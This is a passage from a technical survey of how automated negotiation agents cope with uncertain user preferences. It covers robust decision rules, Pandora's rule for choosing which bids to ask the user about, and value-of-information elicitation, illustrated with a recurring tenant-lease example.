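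Fuzzy versions of NSGA-II and TOPSIS then compare triangles instead of single numbers. Part of the procedure replaces a triangle with its expected value, (low + 2 × middle + high)/4. For a symmetrical triangle this is the mean, so the width affects the bids only through the other comparisons, such as whether two triangles overlap. The 100 functions are the good fits the search happened to find, not a sample from a probability distribution, so their spread depends partly on the search.

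To measure the benefit of the fuzzy component, Bagga and colleagues combined two ways of estimating the user's utilities with three opponent models and ran each combination with and without it. They used two domains, with 20%, 40% or 60% of the bids ranked. The fuzzy version had higher utility per agreement in 25 of the 36 comparisons, lower utility in six and the same utility in five. The average gain was about 0.04.

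The gains averaged 0.03 with 20% of the bids ranked, 0.02 with 40% and 0.06 with 60%. This is odd, because if the benefit came from allowing for uncertainty about the user, it should be smallest when the most bids are ranked. The fuzzy component also covers the opponent's utilities, which may explain some of the gain. The comparison again leaves out failed negotiations, and in the larger domain even the shortest ranking contained over 600 bids.

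In a tournament with 10 or 20 ranked bids, the fuzzy agent got a utility of 0.90 to 0.99 per agreement, more than AgentGG, KakeSoba or SAGA in every domain. Bagga and colleagues also report that its joint utility was higher than the original ANESIA's. But in the domain with 3,072 bids, it reached agreement in only a quarter of its sessions, while its rivals did so in 60% or more. If failed sessions counted as zero, its average there would be about 0.23 with 10 ranked bids, against 0.46 for KakeSoba.

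### Guarding against the worst function

An agent can also choose without averaging, as Armbruster and Delage do, by taking the option with the highest utility under the worst plausible function. *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (2026) summarises their argument that it is risky to rely on one fitted function when others nearby are just as plausible. Under this rule, the tenant's agent would refuse both contracts, because it can count on only 0.45 from one and 0.40 from the other.

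Minimax regret, the rule from the data-centre study, is less one-sided because it also counts the loss from turning down a good deal. With the two candidate functions, signing the six-month contract could leave the tenant 0.05 worse off and refusing it could leave her 0.10 worse off, so the agent signs. For the 12-month contract the two figures are reversed, so the agent refuses. Using the means led to the same two mistakes. Minimax regret and the means always lead to the same decision when an agent has two equally probable functions and must choose between one contract and a known alternative.

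The mean and minimax regret can lead to different decisions once the agent has reason to believe one function more than the other. If the true function had a probability of 0.7, the means would lead to the right decision on both contracts, while the minimax regret decisions would stay the same because that method ignores probabilities. *Distributionally Preference Robust Optimization in Multi-Attribute Decision Making* (2022) gives the example of a hypothetical shopper, Hannah, with two inconsistent utility functions, and considers the mean more reasonable than the worst case because her past purchases are informative. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012) recommends minimax regret when such information isn't easily available.

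Minimizing maximum regret can give a weak guarantee when the user has answered only a few questions. Among the utility functions that fit the tenant's ranking of five contracts with a margin of 0.01, the six-month contract could be worth anything from 0.04 to 0.98. The maximum regret is 0.46 for signing it and 0.48 for refusing, so the agent signs. Without the margin, both regrets are 0.5 and the rule favors neither choice.

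Computation is a further obstacle. For an additive utility function, finding the largest possible loss from choosing one contract over another takes one linear program with the same constraints as the ranking. This is manageable for eighteen contracts. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) reports that direct computation is often infeasible in larger problems. Bargaining makes the problem larger because the agent chooses a plan rather than a contract. With three turns left and no repeated bids, the tenant's agent has 4,896 plans, which form about 24 million ordered pairs to compare.

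## Deciding whether to ask the user about an offer

The agent that Baarslag and Gerding designed can, unlike ANESIA, ask the user during a negotiation what a particular bid is worth to her. Her answer is exact, but each question has an elicitation cost, which they subtract from the utility of the outcome. A deal worth 0.8 that took two questions at 0.1 each counts as 0.6.

Baarslag and Gerding let the agent propose or accept only bids it has asked the user about, because a bid whose value the agent knows only roughly might be worse than no deal. Before each move, the agent therefore has to decide which bids to ask about, if any.

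### The negotiation value of a bid

A bid the user loves is little use if the opponent will refuse it. The agent scores each known bid *b* by its negotiation value,

v(b) = p(b) × U(b) + (1 − p(b)) × α,

where p(b) is the probability that the opponent accepts and α is the aspiration level, the utility the agent expects from carrying on after a refusal. To calculate α exactly, the agent would have to reason through every way the talks could continue. It uses a simple schedule instead, such as one that starts high and falls to the reservation value at the deadline.

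The agent then plays the known bid with the highest negotiation value. If the opponent has already offered that bid, playing it means accepting the offer. Ending the talks also counts as a known bid, with the reservation value as its utility.

A high aspiration level (α) favours valuable bids that the opponent is unlikely to accept. With α at 0.7, a bid worth 0.9 that the opponent accepts one time in ten has a negotiation value of 0.72, which is higher than that of a certain deal worth 0.6. With α at 0.2, the same bid has a value of only 0.27.

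### The recursive problem

Suppose the best negotiation value among the known bids is *y*. If the agent asks about another bid and its value turns out to be higher than *y*, the agent has a better move. If not, it has paid for the question and still has *y*. In both cases it can then ask about something else. Write C for the set of bids it hasn't asked about and W(C, y) for the expected result of asking optimally from here on. Then

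W(C, y) = max { y, max over b in C of [ −c(b) + E W(C without b, max(y, v(b))) ] },

where c(b) is the cost of asking about *b*. The first term is the result of stopping now. The expectation in the second is over the answers the user might give.

An agent could in principle solve this by working backwards from the case where it has asked about every bid, but it would need a solution for each possible set C at every possible *y*. Ten bids have 1,024 possible sets, and twenty have over a million.

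### Pandora's rule

Baarslag and Gerding noticed that the economist Weitzman had already solved this problem in another form. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) describes Pandora facing a row of closed boxes. Each box contains an unknown prize and costs something to open. She may stop at any time and keep the best prize she has found. In the negotiation, a box is a bid, opening it means asking the user about it, and the prize is the bid's negotiation value.

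Weitzman gave each box an index *z*, which he called its reservation price. (It has nothing to do with the user's reservation value.) It is the number that solves

E[max(v − z, 0)] = c.

If Pandora already had a prize worth exactly a box's index, *z*, she would gain nothing on average by opening that box. Her best policy is to open the boxes in descending order of index and stop once her best prize exceeds every remaining index. Each index depends only on its own box, so the agent can calculate them all once and sort them.

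The best option to explore first may not be the one worth most on its own. In Weitzman's example, a firm is considering two technologies for making the same product. Alpha costs 15 to develop and saves 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes twice as long, and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. On its own, alpha is worth 55.5 and omega only 19.7, but the firm should start with omega, which gives 56.3 on average against 55.9 for starting with alpha. The firm can then skip alpha if omega succeeds and still develop it if omega fails. Only the upper part of a box's prize distribution affects its index, because Pandora can ignore a bad prize.

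Weitzman proved the rule by showing that moving the box with the highest index to the front always improves a plan that starts with another box. Almost forty years later, Kleinberg and others published a new interpretation, which the survey *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) describes. In one version of their argument, a backer pays for all the agent's questions. In return, the backer keeps any amount by which the chosen bid's value exceeds its index.

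The index is defined so that the excess equals the cost of the question on average. The backer therefore breaks even if the agent always chooses a bid when its value exceeds its index, and loses money if the agent sometimes doesn't. So the agent does at least as well with a backer as without one. With a backer, it receives the smaller of the chosen bid's value and index, and pays nothing. No policy can do better on average than always getting the largest of these capped values.

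Asking in order of the indices, highest first, achieves this maximum. A bid that exceeds its own index also exceeds all the remaining indices, so the agent chooses it at once and the backer breaks even. If the agent stops with a bid below its index, no other bid has a higher capped value.

### Alice buys software

Baarslag and Gerding illustrate the rule with a user called Alice, whose agent is buying software for her. The supplier has offered two packages, one risky and one safe. The agent could also propose a premium package, which the supplier would accept with probability one half. Not buying gives Alice a utility of 0.2, and each question lowers her utility by 0.2. The talks are nearly over, so α is also 0.2. The agent considers every utility within the stated ranges equally likely.

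| Package | Utility to Alice | Negotiation value | Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risky | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.37 |
| Premium | 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.50 to 0.55 | 0.325 |
| Safe | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.30 |

For the risky package, the expected excess over *z* is (1 − z)²/2. Setting this equal to 0.2 gives z = 1 − √0.4, or about 0.37. The other two packages are certain to be worth more than their indices, so each index is the mean negotiation value minus the cost (0.525 − 0.2 and 0.5 − 0.2).

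The agent asks about the risky package first. If Alice values it above 0.325, the agent accepts it. Otherwise, the agent asks about the premium package. It proposes that package whatever she answers, because the package's negotiation value is at least 0.5.

| Policy | Average result after costs |
| --- | --- |
| Break off without asking | 0.20 |
| Ask only about the safe package | 0.30 |
| Ask only about the risky package | 0.32 |
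| Ask only about the premium package | 0.325 |
| Ask about the risky package, then the premium one if necessary | 0.353 |

If Alice would answer only one question, the agent should ask about the premium package. It asks about the risky package first only because it can ask another question if that package turns out to be disappointing.

### The experiment

Baarslag and Gerding tested the rule in 200 simulated scenarios with ten bids each. They gave every bid a random probability distribution and drew its true utility from it. The reservation value was 0.25, and they varied the cost of a question from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. The opponent accepted a fixed set of bids and chose its own offers from that set at random. The agent started with only a probability that each bid was in the set. They ran every scenario ten times and compared Pandora's rule with four other ways of choosing questions:

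- ask about a random bid in every round
- ask about all ten bids
- ask about the bids with the highest expected negotiation value minus cost
- do the same, but also ask about every bid the opponent offers

All the agents used the same rule for choosing offers, so any difference in results came from the questions they asked. Pandora's rule gave the highest average utility at every question cost between 0.1 and 0.7. When questions were free, it did exactly as well as asking about everything. Its average utility fell slowly as the cost rose, until at about 0.65 the best policy was to ask nothing and break off the negotiation. The two benchmarks based on expected value came next. They undervalue risky bids because they don't account for the chance to ask again after a disappointing answer.

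The aspiration level made little difference. Baarslag and Gerding report that the "Boulware" schedule (the term means holding out until late) did slightly worse than the "Conceder" schedule in most cases. But under their printed formula, the "Boulware" level has fallen from 0.5 to 0.28 halfway to the deadline, while the "Conceder" level is still 0.49, so either the formula or the labels must be reversed.

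### Making an offer without asking

Requiring the agent to ask before it offers lowers Alice's expected result. If the agent proposed the premium package without asking her, the expected result would be 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.525, compared with 0.353 for the best policy that obeys the rule. Even accepting the safe package without asking her would give 0.5. The rule is meant to protect her from deals below her reservation value, but the premium and safe packages are both worth at least 0.4 to her, and only the risky package could be worth less.

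*Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2022) studies a version of the problem, which it credits to Doval, in which Pandora may take a box without opening it. *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2022) points out that an unopened box is then equivalent to a free, certain prize equal to the box's mean. Pandora should never take a box unopened while another closed box has an index above that mean. Alice's risky package has an index above the premium package's mean of 0.525 only if a question costs less than about 0.11. If a question costs 0.2, her agent should ask nothing and propose the premium package.

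This version has no simple solution. In Doval's example with three boxes, the contents of the first determine which of the other two to open next, so no fixed order is optimal. According to *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem*, the best policy still has some structure, because Pandora would only ever take one particular box unopened.

The requirement to ask a question before making an offer also affects the experiment. With uniform distributions, a rough calculation suggests that an agent could average about 0.73 without asking anything, by proposing the bids in order of mean utility until the opponent accepted one, assuming there were enough rounds to try them all. Knowing all ten utilities exactly, with nothing deducted for questions, would raise the average only to about 0.76. The experiment is good evidence that Pandora's rule is the best of the five ways to choose questions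 when the agent has to ask, but it doesn't show that the questions were worth asking. Breaking off can benefit the agent only because every offer requires a question that reduces its payoff.

A user might want a guarantee that her agent will never accept an offer below her reservation value. The agent would then need to ask her only about offers that might fall below it.

### Related utilities, imprecise answers and a wrong prior

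Pandora's rule requires the prizes to be independent. The utilities of contracts usually aren't, since two contracts with the same rent share part of their value. The rule can therefore fail for the tenant's agent, which has two equally likely utility functions. Suppose the landlord would sign either the six-month contract at 900 from April (worth 0.45 or 0.60 under the two functions respectively) or the 12-month contract at 1100 from March (0.55 or 0.40), and asking a question lowers utility by 0.03. If the agent treats the two utilities as independent, the contracts' indices are 0.54 and 0.49.

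The agent asks about the six-month contract, and the tenant answers 0.45. The remaining index is below her reservation value of 0.5, so the agent ends the negotiation, which leaves her with 0.47 after the cost of the question. But her answer also shows which utility function is true. Under that function the 12-month contract is worth 0.55, so the agent could have signed it for a net result of 0.52.

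If the tenant's preferences are additive and the agent knows the best and worst value of each issue, the agent can calculate the utility of all eighteen contracts from four well-chosen exact answers. Baarslag and Gerding acknowledge that asking about the weights of the issues would be more effective with an additive function, but leave this for future work. Weitzman thought it plausible that Pandora should favour a box whose contents tell her something about the other boxes, but he saw no simple rule for doing so.

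Exact answers are also unrealistic, because people perform badly in standard gambles. Baarslag and Gerding suggest that the agent could ask for comparisons and convert them into utilities, for instance with the Borda count, but the results would be estimates. When answers are imprecise, the agent should calculate the index from the range of estimates it might hold after the answer. If that range is 0.25 to 0.75 for the risky package, its index falls from 0.37 to 0.30, and the agent should ask about the premium package first. Many practical questions only narrow the range, so the agent may need to ask several for one bid.

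The agent also needs to know the distributions in advance. Baarslag and Gerding suggest estimating them from earlier negotiations or population averages but don't pursue this, and their experiment gave the agent the correct distributions. Pandora's rule is sensitive to the top of each range, and an agent with little data will probably know least about the extremes. If Alice's utility for the risky package actually ranged from 0 to 0.8, the package's correct index would be 0.23, the lowest of the three.

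Bids also differ from boxes because Pandora keeps one prize, while an agent whose offer is refused goes on to make another. The user's answer about the second-best bid is therefore useful if the best bid is refused, but it adds nothing in the model because α doesn't depend on which bids the agent knows. The policy is optimal for one round of questions with α taken as given, but not for the whole negotiation.

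### What a question costs

A cost of 0.2 is hard to interpret without comparing it to something the user cares about. For the tenant, lowering the rent from 1000 to 900 is worth 0.18 and saves 1,200 over a 12-month lease. At that rate, a question costing 0.2 would bother her as much as losing more than 1,300. If she would pay 5 to avoid a question, its cost is only 0.00075, and her agent could ask about all eighteen contracts for a total cost of less than 0.02. The costs at which Pandora's rule had a clear lead, 0.1 to 0.7, correspond to roughly 670 to 4,700 per question. Costs of 0.1 to 0.7 might be realistic for a small purchase, or if each question is a long interview, but not for one simple question about a year's lease.

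Research on computer notifications has measured the cost of interrupting a user in dollars. For *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption* (2003), Horvitz and Apacible asked users how much they would pay to avoid various interruptions, such as a phone call or an on-screen alert, in states of high, medium and low interruption cost. Their software estimated the probability of each state from the user's computer activity and calendar, a camera and a microphone. The expected cost of an interruption was the average of the dollar amounts, weighted by these probabilities. *Bayesphone* used the same kind of question about phone calls during meetings.

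Horvitz and Apacible recorded three people for five hours each, had them label the recordings, and reported individual results for two of them. The software identified the correct state 73% of the time for one and 64% for the other, while always guessing the most common state would have scored 53% and 37%. These figures may be optimistic, because the test data were two-second slices taken at random from the same sessions as the training data. When the researchers tested each of these two people's models on the other person, accuracy fell to 28% and 32%, worse than guessing the most common state. A designer therefore can't assume that interruption costs measured on a few people apply to everyone.

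The dollar amounts also cover only the interruption, and someone who answers a question about a lease has to think about it too. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) separates the burden of being notified, the time the person spends answering, and the delay while the agent waits. In a negotiation the delay could matter most, because the landlord may let the flat to someone else, but Baarslag and Gerding treat questions as taking no time.

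Wang and colleagues consider a person who supervises several agents and can answer only one question at a time. They prove that no ranking calculated separately for each agent is optimal, because each question delays the others. A tenant with three agents negotiating for her at once would therefore need some coordination between them. Wang and colleagues assume the costs in their model rather than measuring them.

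The cost of a question probably also depends on how many the user has already answered. Baarslag and Gerding write that their method works for any cost function, but the proof requires the cost of each question to stay fixed while the agent is asking. If the second question to Alice cost 0.4 instead of 0.2, it would never be worth asking. The agent should then ask about the premium package first, although the indices calculated at 0.2 would still rank the risky one first.

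None of this research measures a question's burden on a real user on the same scale as the utility of a deal. In *A user modeling approach for reasoning about interaction sensitive to bother*, Cohen, Jung and colleagues offer a framework for weighing the bother of a question and apply it to decisions in hospital emergency rooms. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) limits how many times language-model agents can interrupt users, but its users are simulated, and two paid annotators rated the conversations for burden. A more direct test would let real users choose between answering another question and accepting a slightly worse deal, and vary how much worse the deal was until they switched.

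Questions may also have effects that a simple penalty for asking leaves out. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people use a language-model assistant for everyday decisions such as finding a flat or planning a trip. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone then received one sound recommendation and two that each broke a stated requirement. Those who had answered the questions were more satisfied, so two relevant questions may not be a burden, although the participants were paid for their time.

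People who had been asked questions spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including the faulty ones. They accepted faults more often in parts of the decision that a question had covered, even though the questions had nothing to do with the broken requirement. If a negotiating agent relies on its user to read the contract before signing, asking her questions first could therefore make her less likely to catch its mistakes.

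## Choosing which question to ask

Pandora's rule assumes that one question reveals exactly what a bid is worth to the user. A person can more easily answer a yes/no question, such as whether a contract is worth more than 0.75 to her. The agent can ask this without expressing the contract's worth as a number, by using a single step of the standard gamble with the probability of the best contract set at 0.75.

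The user's answer only narrows the range of possible utilities, so the agent has to choose a cut-off as well as a bid to ask about. It also has to judge whether knowing the utility slightly better is worth bothering the user. Baarslag and Kaisers value an answer by how much it improves the deal the agent can expect to reach.

### The expected value of information

Write *p* for the agent's current belief about the user's utilities and *p*|*r* for its belief after she gives answer *r* to question *q*. The expected value of information is

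EVOI(q) = Σ_r P(r) · max_π EEU(π, p|r) − max_π EEU(π, p).

The second term is the expected result of the agent's best plan if it asks nothing. For the first term, the agent finds its best plan after each possible answer and averages the expected results, weighted by how likely each answer is. A question's value is never negative, because the agent can always keep its old plan, and it is positive only if some answer would lead the agent to a better one. The agent subtracts a penalty for asking each question from that question's value, then asks the question with the largest difference if that difference is above zero.

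Chajewska, Koller and Parr had used the same measure to choose questions for their prenatal patients, and *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012) applies it to yes/no questions with a cut-off. Negotiation makes the calculation harder because a plan is a sequence of offers, and the agent must recompute the best sequence for every possible answer to every question.

### The best sequence of offers before a deadline

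Baarslag and Kaisers give the agent a fixed number of offers, *D*, and assume that the opponent accepts each bid with a known probability, independently of the others. Once the agent has chosen its bids, the order is easy to find. If bids *x* and *y* are the next two in the plan, proposing *y* first instead of *x* changes the expected result from that point by

α(x) · α(y) · (E[u(y)] − E[u(x)]).

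The order of two bids matters only if the opponent would accept both, so the agent should first offer the one with the higher mean utility, however unlikely the opponent is to accept it.

Choosing the bids takes more work. Suppose the tenant's agent is considering four contracts that start in March. The table shows how far each contract's utility exceeds her reservation value of 0.5.

| Contract | Utility above 0.5 | Chance that the landlord accepts | Expected gain as the only offer |
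| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 900, 12 months | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.040 |
| 1000, 12 months | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.160 |
| 1000, 24 months | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.077 |
| 1100, 12 months | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |

Their algorithm is greedy, so it adds one offer at a time and never removes one. It starts with the 12-month contract at 1000, which has the highest gain as a single offer. It then pairs that contract with each of the others, putting each pair in the right order. The expected gain is 0.187 with the 900 contract, 0.199 with the 24-month contract and 0.183 with the 1100 contract, so the algorithm adds the 24-month contract. If there is time for a third offer, the 900 contract raises the gain to 0.223 and the 1100 contract only to 0.205.

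The agent therefore adds the 900 contract last but proposes it first. As a single offer, the 900 contract is slightly worse than the 1100 contract, but the agent would reach the 1100 contract only if the landlord refused both contracts at 1000, which has a probability of 0.15.

Baarslag and Kaisers prove that this greedy method always finds the best plan, although greedy methods often fail because an early choice rules out a better combination. Their proof uses a result from the economics of simultaneous search, where a standard example is a student who applies to several colleges and attends the best one that admits her. Similarly, an agent that proposes its bids from best to worst ends up with the best bid in its plan that the opponent would accept.

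Choosing greedily works here because the bid with the highest expected gain as a single offer belongs in a best plan of any length. If a plan leaves that bid out, the agent can put it in place of the next bid below it in utility, or in place of the last bid if all of them have higher utility. This never lowers the expected result, because the new bid has the higher expected gain, and although the agent may now reach the later bids less often, those bids are all worth less.

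Once that bid is fixed, the agent chooses the remaining bids by solving the same kind of problem with adjusted utilities. It subtracts the fixed bid's expected gain from the utility of every better bid, and multiplies the utility of every worse bid by the probability that the opponent refuses the fixed one. These adjustments keep the bids in the same order, so the argument applies again. In the example, the 900 contract's utility falls from 0.50 to 0.34 and the 24-month contract's from 0.11 to 0.055. Multiplying each adjusted utility by that contract's chance of acceptance gives 0.027 and 0.039, the amounts the two contracts added to the gain of 0.160.

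With three turns left and eighteen contracts, the algorithm evaluates 51 plans (18 + 17 + 16) instead of all 4,896. For a fixed number of turns, the computation needed to choose a question grows with the number of questions times the number of bids, or with the cube of the number of bids if the agent can ask the user to compare any two bids.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, because a landlord who refuses 1000 for a year will surely refuse 900. The agent can correct for this by updating the probabilities and planning again after each refusal.

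### An offer of energy now or later

Baarslag and Kaisers illustrate the value of a question with Alice, who belongs to a group of households that trade energy. Her agent can offer a neighbour part of her battery's capacity now, a deal with a known utility *u* to her. It can also offer some energy in 15 minutes. The agent considers any utility from 0.5 to 1 equally likely for the later deal, because it doesn't know how much power her solar panels will produce or how much she will use. There is time to make both offers, and the agent can ask Alice whether the later deal is worth more than 0.75 to her.

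The later deal has a mean utility of 0.75. As long as *u* is below that, the agent will propose the later deal first if it doesn't ask. If Alice says yes, the mean rises to 7/8 and the plan stays the same. If she says no, the mean falls to 5/8, and the agent should reverse the order if *u* is above 5/8. Reversing it gains (u − 5/8) times both acceptance probabilities. Alice says no with probability one half, so for *u* between 5/8 and 3/4

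EVOI = (u/2 − 5/16) · α(now) · α(later).

If *u* is 0.7 and the neighbour accepts each deal with probability 0.8, the question is worth 0.0375 × 0.64 = 0.024. The agent should not ask if the burden of asking is greater than that. Even if the neighbour were certain to accept both deals, the question could not be worth more than 1/16. If *u* is below 5/8, the question is worth nothing, because the agent would propose the later deal first whatever Alice said.

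These figures assume that Alice answers correctly. Boutilier's model also includes the probability of a mistaken yes or no. If one answer in ten is wrong, a "no" lowers the mean only to 0.65, and the value of the question falls from 0.024 to 0.016. If three in ten are wrong, a "no" leaves the mean at 0.7 and the question has no value.

### When to stop asking

After each answer, the agent updates its beliefs and recalculates the value of each remaining question. When no question is valuable enough to justify asking it, the agent makes its next offer. The opponent's reply may change the acceptance probabilities, so a question the agent skipped earlier may become worth asking.

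This stopping rule looks only one question ahead, so Boutilier's objection to myopic methods applies to it. Suppose the tenant can have one flat worth 0.72 to her, or another worth 0.4, plus 0.2 if she would use the balcony and 0.2 if she would use the parking space. The agent assigns each use an independent probability of 0.5, so the second flat has a mean value of 0.6. Learning that she would use one of them raises the mean only to 0.7, which is still below 0.72. Neither question alone can change the choice, so a myopic agent takes the first flat without asking. But if each question reduces her utility by 0.005, the agent should ask about the balcony and, if she says yes, about the parking space. There is one chance in four that she would use both, which would make the second flat worth 0.8. The expected gain is 0.02, and the questions reduce her utility by 0.0075 on average.

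Baarslag and Kaisers point out that the agent could evaluate several questions at a time, but 258 questions form 66,564 ordered pairs. Boutilier proposed doing most of the computation in advance. His program learns to approximate the value of each kind of question, including the value of the questions that might follow, for a wide range of beliefs, so it can respond quickly while the user waits. Baarslag and Kaisers argue that a myopic rule may be preferable if the opponent model changes often, since a long plan of questions would soon be out of date.

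### The test against entropy

They tested the rule on three small domains from the 2012 ANAC competition. In the first, about buying a laptop, many deals suited both sides. The second, about booking a flight, had good and bad deals for both. In the third, called Fifty-fifty, one side's gain was the other's loss. The agent could make ten offers. The opponent made none but accepted any offer in a fixed set, and the agent knew only how likely each offer was to be in that set.

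The agent could ask whether a bid's utility was above 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, which makes nine possible questions per bid. The paper reports 258 possible questions, which is probably an average over the three domains because it isn't a multiple of nine. The simulated user always answered truthfully.

The main rival agents chose questions by entropy, a measure of uncertainty. They asked the question whose probability of a "yes" answer was closest to one half, and stopped after a fixed number of questions. All the agents chose their offers in the same way.

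The value-of-information agent did significantly better than every version of the entropy agent at every question cost. When questions were free, it did nearly as well as an agent that knew the user's utilities exactly, and the remaining gap was due to the coarse cut-offs. When a question cost less than 6% of the maximum utility, it also did significantly better than an agent that asked nothing. For the tenant, that 6% is equivalent to about 400 in rent over a year.

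This threshold is probably too generous for an agent that already knows something about its user. In the experiment, the agent began with the same belief about every bid, so without asking questions it could choose bids only by how likely the opponent was to accept them. In Fifty-fifty, the bids the opponent is most likely to accept are the worst for the user. Starting with even a short ranking would have improved the agent's results when it asked nothing.

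The setting was also unfavourable to the entropy agents. They value a question with an even chance of a "yes" equally whether or not the opponent would ever accept the bid. Because the beliefs about different bids were independent, an agent that asked about an unobtainable bid learned nothing about the others. It would have learned something about them if the utility function had been additive.

### Faster calculations and better cut-offs

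Mohammad and Nakadai sped up the calculation in 2018 with an algorithm called FastVOI. It lists the bids in order of mean utility and stores, for each place in the list, the probability that the negotiation gets that far and the expected utility accumulated up to that point. If an answer would move a bid from tenth place to fourth, the contributions of the first three bids and of those after the tenth stay the same. The agent would now reach the bids that were fourth to ninth only if the opponent had also refused the bid that moved up, so their contributions all shrink by the same factor. FastVOI can therefore work out the new total from a few stored figures instead of planning again. Its running time for each question grows with the logarithm of the number of bids. Mohammad and Nakadai (2019) report in *Optimal Value of Information Based Elicitation During Negotiation* that it achieved the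 same utilities as the original algorithm.

The shortcut assumes that the agent has time to propose every bid and only has to sort them. NegMAS, a software library that includes these methods, plans an offer for every possible bid regardless of how many rounds remain. On the last turn in the example above, a sorted plan would start with the 900 contract, for an expected gain of 0.04, although the 12-month contract at 1000 would give 0.16.

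In the 2019 paper, the agent can choose any cut-off instead of picking from a prepared list. A question about a single bid has zero value if neither answer would change the bid's place in the plan, so the agent looks for cut-offs where a "yes" would move the bid up, a "no" would move it down, or both. If every utility within a range is equally likely, the question's value is a quadratic function of the cut-off for each pair of places the bid could take after a "yes" and a "no", and the agent can calculate the maximum directly.

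In Alice's case, with *u* at 0.7 and both acceptance probabilities at 0.8, a cut-off *t* between 0.5 and 0.9 gives a question worth

0.64 × (0.9 − t) × (t − 0.5).

The best cut-off is 0.7, the utility of the deal the agent already knows about, which raises the question's value from 0.024 to 0.0256. Learning the exact utility of the later deal would be worth the same, because the agent only needs to know which of the two deals is better. A cut-off of 0.9 or more makes the question worthless.

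Mohammad and Nakadai tested their method in ten ANAC scenarios with between 11 and 1,001 possible bids, at question costs from 0 to 0.1. The opponent accepted only bids in the top quarter of its utility range. The agent didn't know this and overestimated the chance that the opponent would accept other bids, which makes the test more realistic than one where the agent has the correct probabilities.

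Both their method and FastVOI obtained higher utility than Pandora's rule, and the difference was significant except at costs below 0.01. Mohammad and Nakadai object that Pandora's rule makes the agent determine a bid's exact utility even after one answer has shown that another bid is better. Choosing the cut-off freely increased utility slightly more, but the improvement over FastVOI was significant only at costs below 0.035. The method also took longer on large problems. In a second test, with randomly generated scenarios, the value-of-information methods were generally more than a thousand times slower than Pandora's rule. A simplified search that stopped at the first acceptable cut-off ran twice as fast as the full search, with no detectable loss of utility.

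The new method chooses the best single question, but it still doesn't plan for later ones. Mohammad and Nakadai also acknowledge that it cannot use the structure of the utility function. If the tenant says a contract at 900 is worth more than 0.75, the agent learns nothing about the other contracts at that rent.

### Halving the possible weights

An agent that assumes an additive function can learn about every bid from one answer. *Automated Negotiation Under User Preference Uncertainty* (Magra, Spreij and colleagues, 2021) proposed choosing questions by how much they reduce uncertainty about the user, without considering the deal. Baarslag and Kaisers co-authored the paper, so they have worked on both approaches.

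They call their measure the information potential. Each answer to a question *q* leaves some share of the utility functions that were possible before, and the potential is based on the answer that leaves the most:

I(q) = min over answers a of −log₂ P(a).

A yes/no question has a potential of at most 1, which it reaches when each answer rules out half the possibilities.

*Querying User Preferences in Automated Negotiation*, by Magra, Baarslag and Spreij, describes a sequence of questions to ask before bargaining begins. The agent needs to know only the user's best and worst bids, and it starts by treating every set of issue weights as equally likely. It asks the user to compare bids in which every issue has either its best or its worst value, so each answer shows which of two groups of issues has the greater total weight. The first question compares two single issues. After each answer, the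 agent adds a new issue to the lighter group and asks again. With *n* issues, each of the first *n* − 1 questions rules out exactly half of the remaining possible weights.

The tenant's agent would first ask whether she prefers a six-month contract at 900 to a 12-month contract at 1100, both from April. She does, so rent has more weight than lease length. The agent then asks her to compare the same six-month contract with the 12-month contract at 1100 starting in March instead. She prefers the 12-month contract, so rent has less weight than lease length and start date together. These two answers rule out three-quarters of the possible weights, including those of the rent-heavy function that misled her agent earlier.

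The second answer also settles whether to accept either contract. The two contracts' utilities add up to 1 because each has the best values exactly where the other has the worst. The one she prefers must therefore be worth at least 0.5, her reservation value, and the other at most 0.5. But the two answers give no information about the scores of the middle rent and the middle lease, which are two of the four numbers the agent needs. With more issues, the later questions also become harder to answer. With eight, the last question asks the user to compare two bids that differ on every issue.

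Magra and colleagues compared the guaranteed halving with randomly chosen questions of the same type, leaving out any whose answer the agent could already infer. For three to eight issues, the random questions left a set of weights at least as large in 74% to 90% of cases. Many of these cases can be ties. With three issues and one question, the random choice does equally well half the time, worse three times in eight and better once in eight. The method's advantage is therefore smaller than the percentages suggest, and comes mostly from avoiding unlucky choices of question.

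### Learning about the user or improving the deal

The two aims can lead to different questions even when the agent's beliefs are the same. Suppose the landlord makes a final offer of 900 for six months from April, and the tenant's agent knows the best and worst value of each issue but nothing about their weights. The contract's utility equals the weight of the rent. The mean of that weight is one third, so the agent would refuse the offer if it asked nothing.

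| Question | Chance of "yes" | Information potential | Value for this decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does rent have more weight than the lease? | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Does rent have more weight than the lease and the date together? | 1/4 | 0.415 | 0.042 |

An agent that wants to learn as much as possible about the tenant asks the first question. A "yes" would raise the mean weight of the rent to 0.5, which makes the contract only as good as no deal, so the answer cannot improve the decision. The second question leaves more uncertainty on average, but its answer shows whether the contract is worth more than 0.5. For this decision, that answer is as valuable as knowing all the weights.

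Boutilier argues for the narrower aim in general terms, on the grounds that the utilities of outcomes that are impossible in a given situation do not affect the decision, and that even relevant information may matter too little to be worth obtaining. Robu and Klein similarly hold that a mediator should look for an outcome close to the best both sides can achieve together, and does not need to learn one party's preferences exhaustively.

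Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, tested choosing questions by their value in language-model agents, though not in negotiation. The tasks included booking flights, shopping, guessing an animal and diagnosing an illness, and a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess. Choosing questions by their value matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One alternative asked questions until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold, regardless of how serious a mistake would be. The model had to estimate the probabilities itself, including how the user would answer, so the method depends on those estimates being reasonable.

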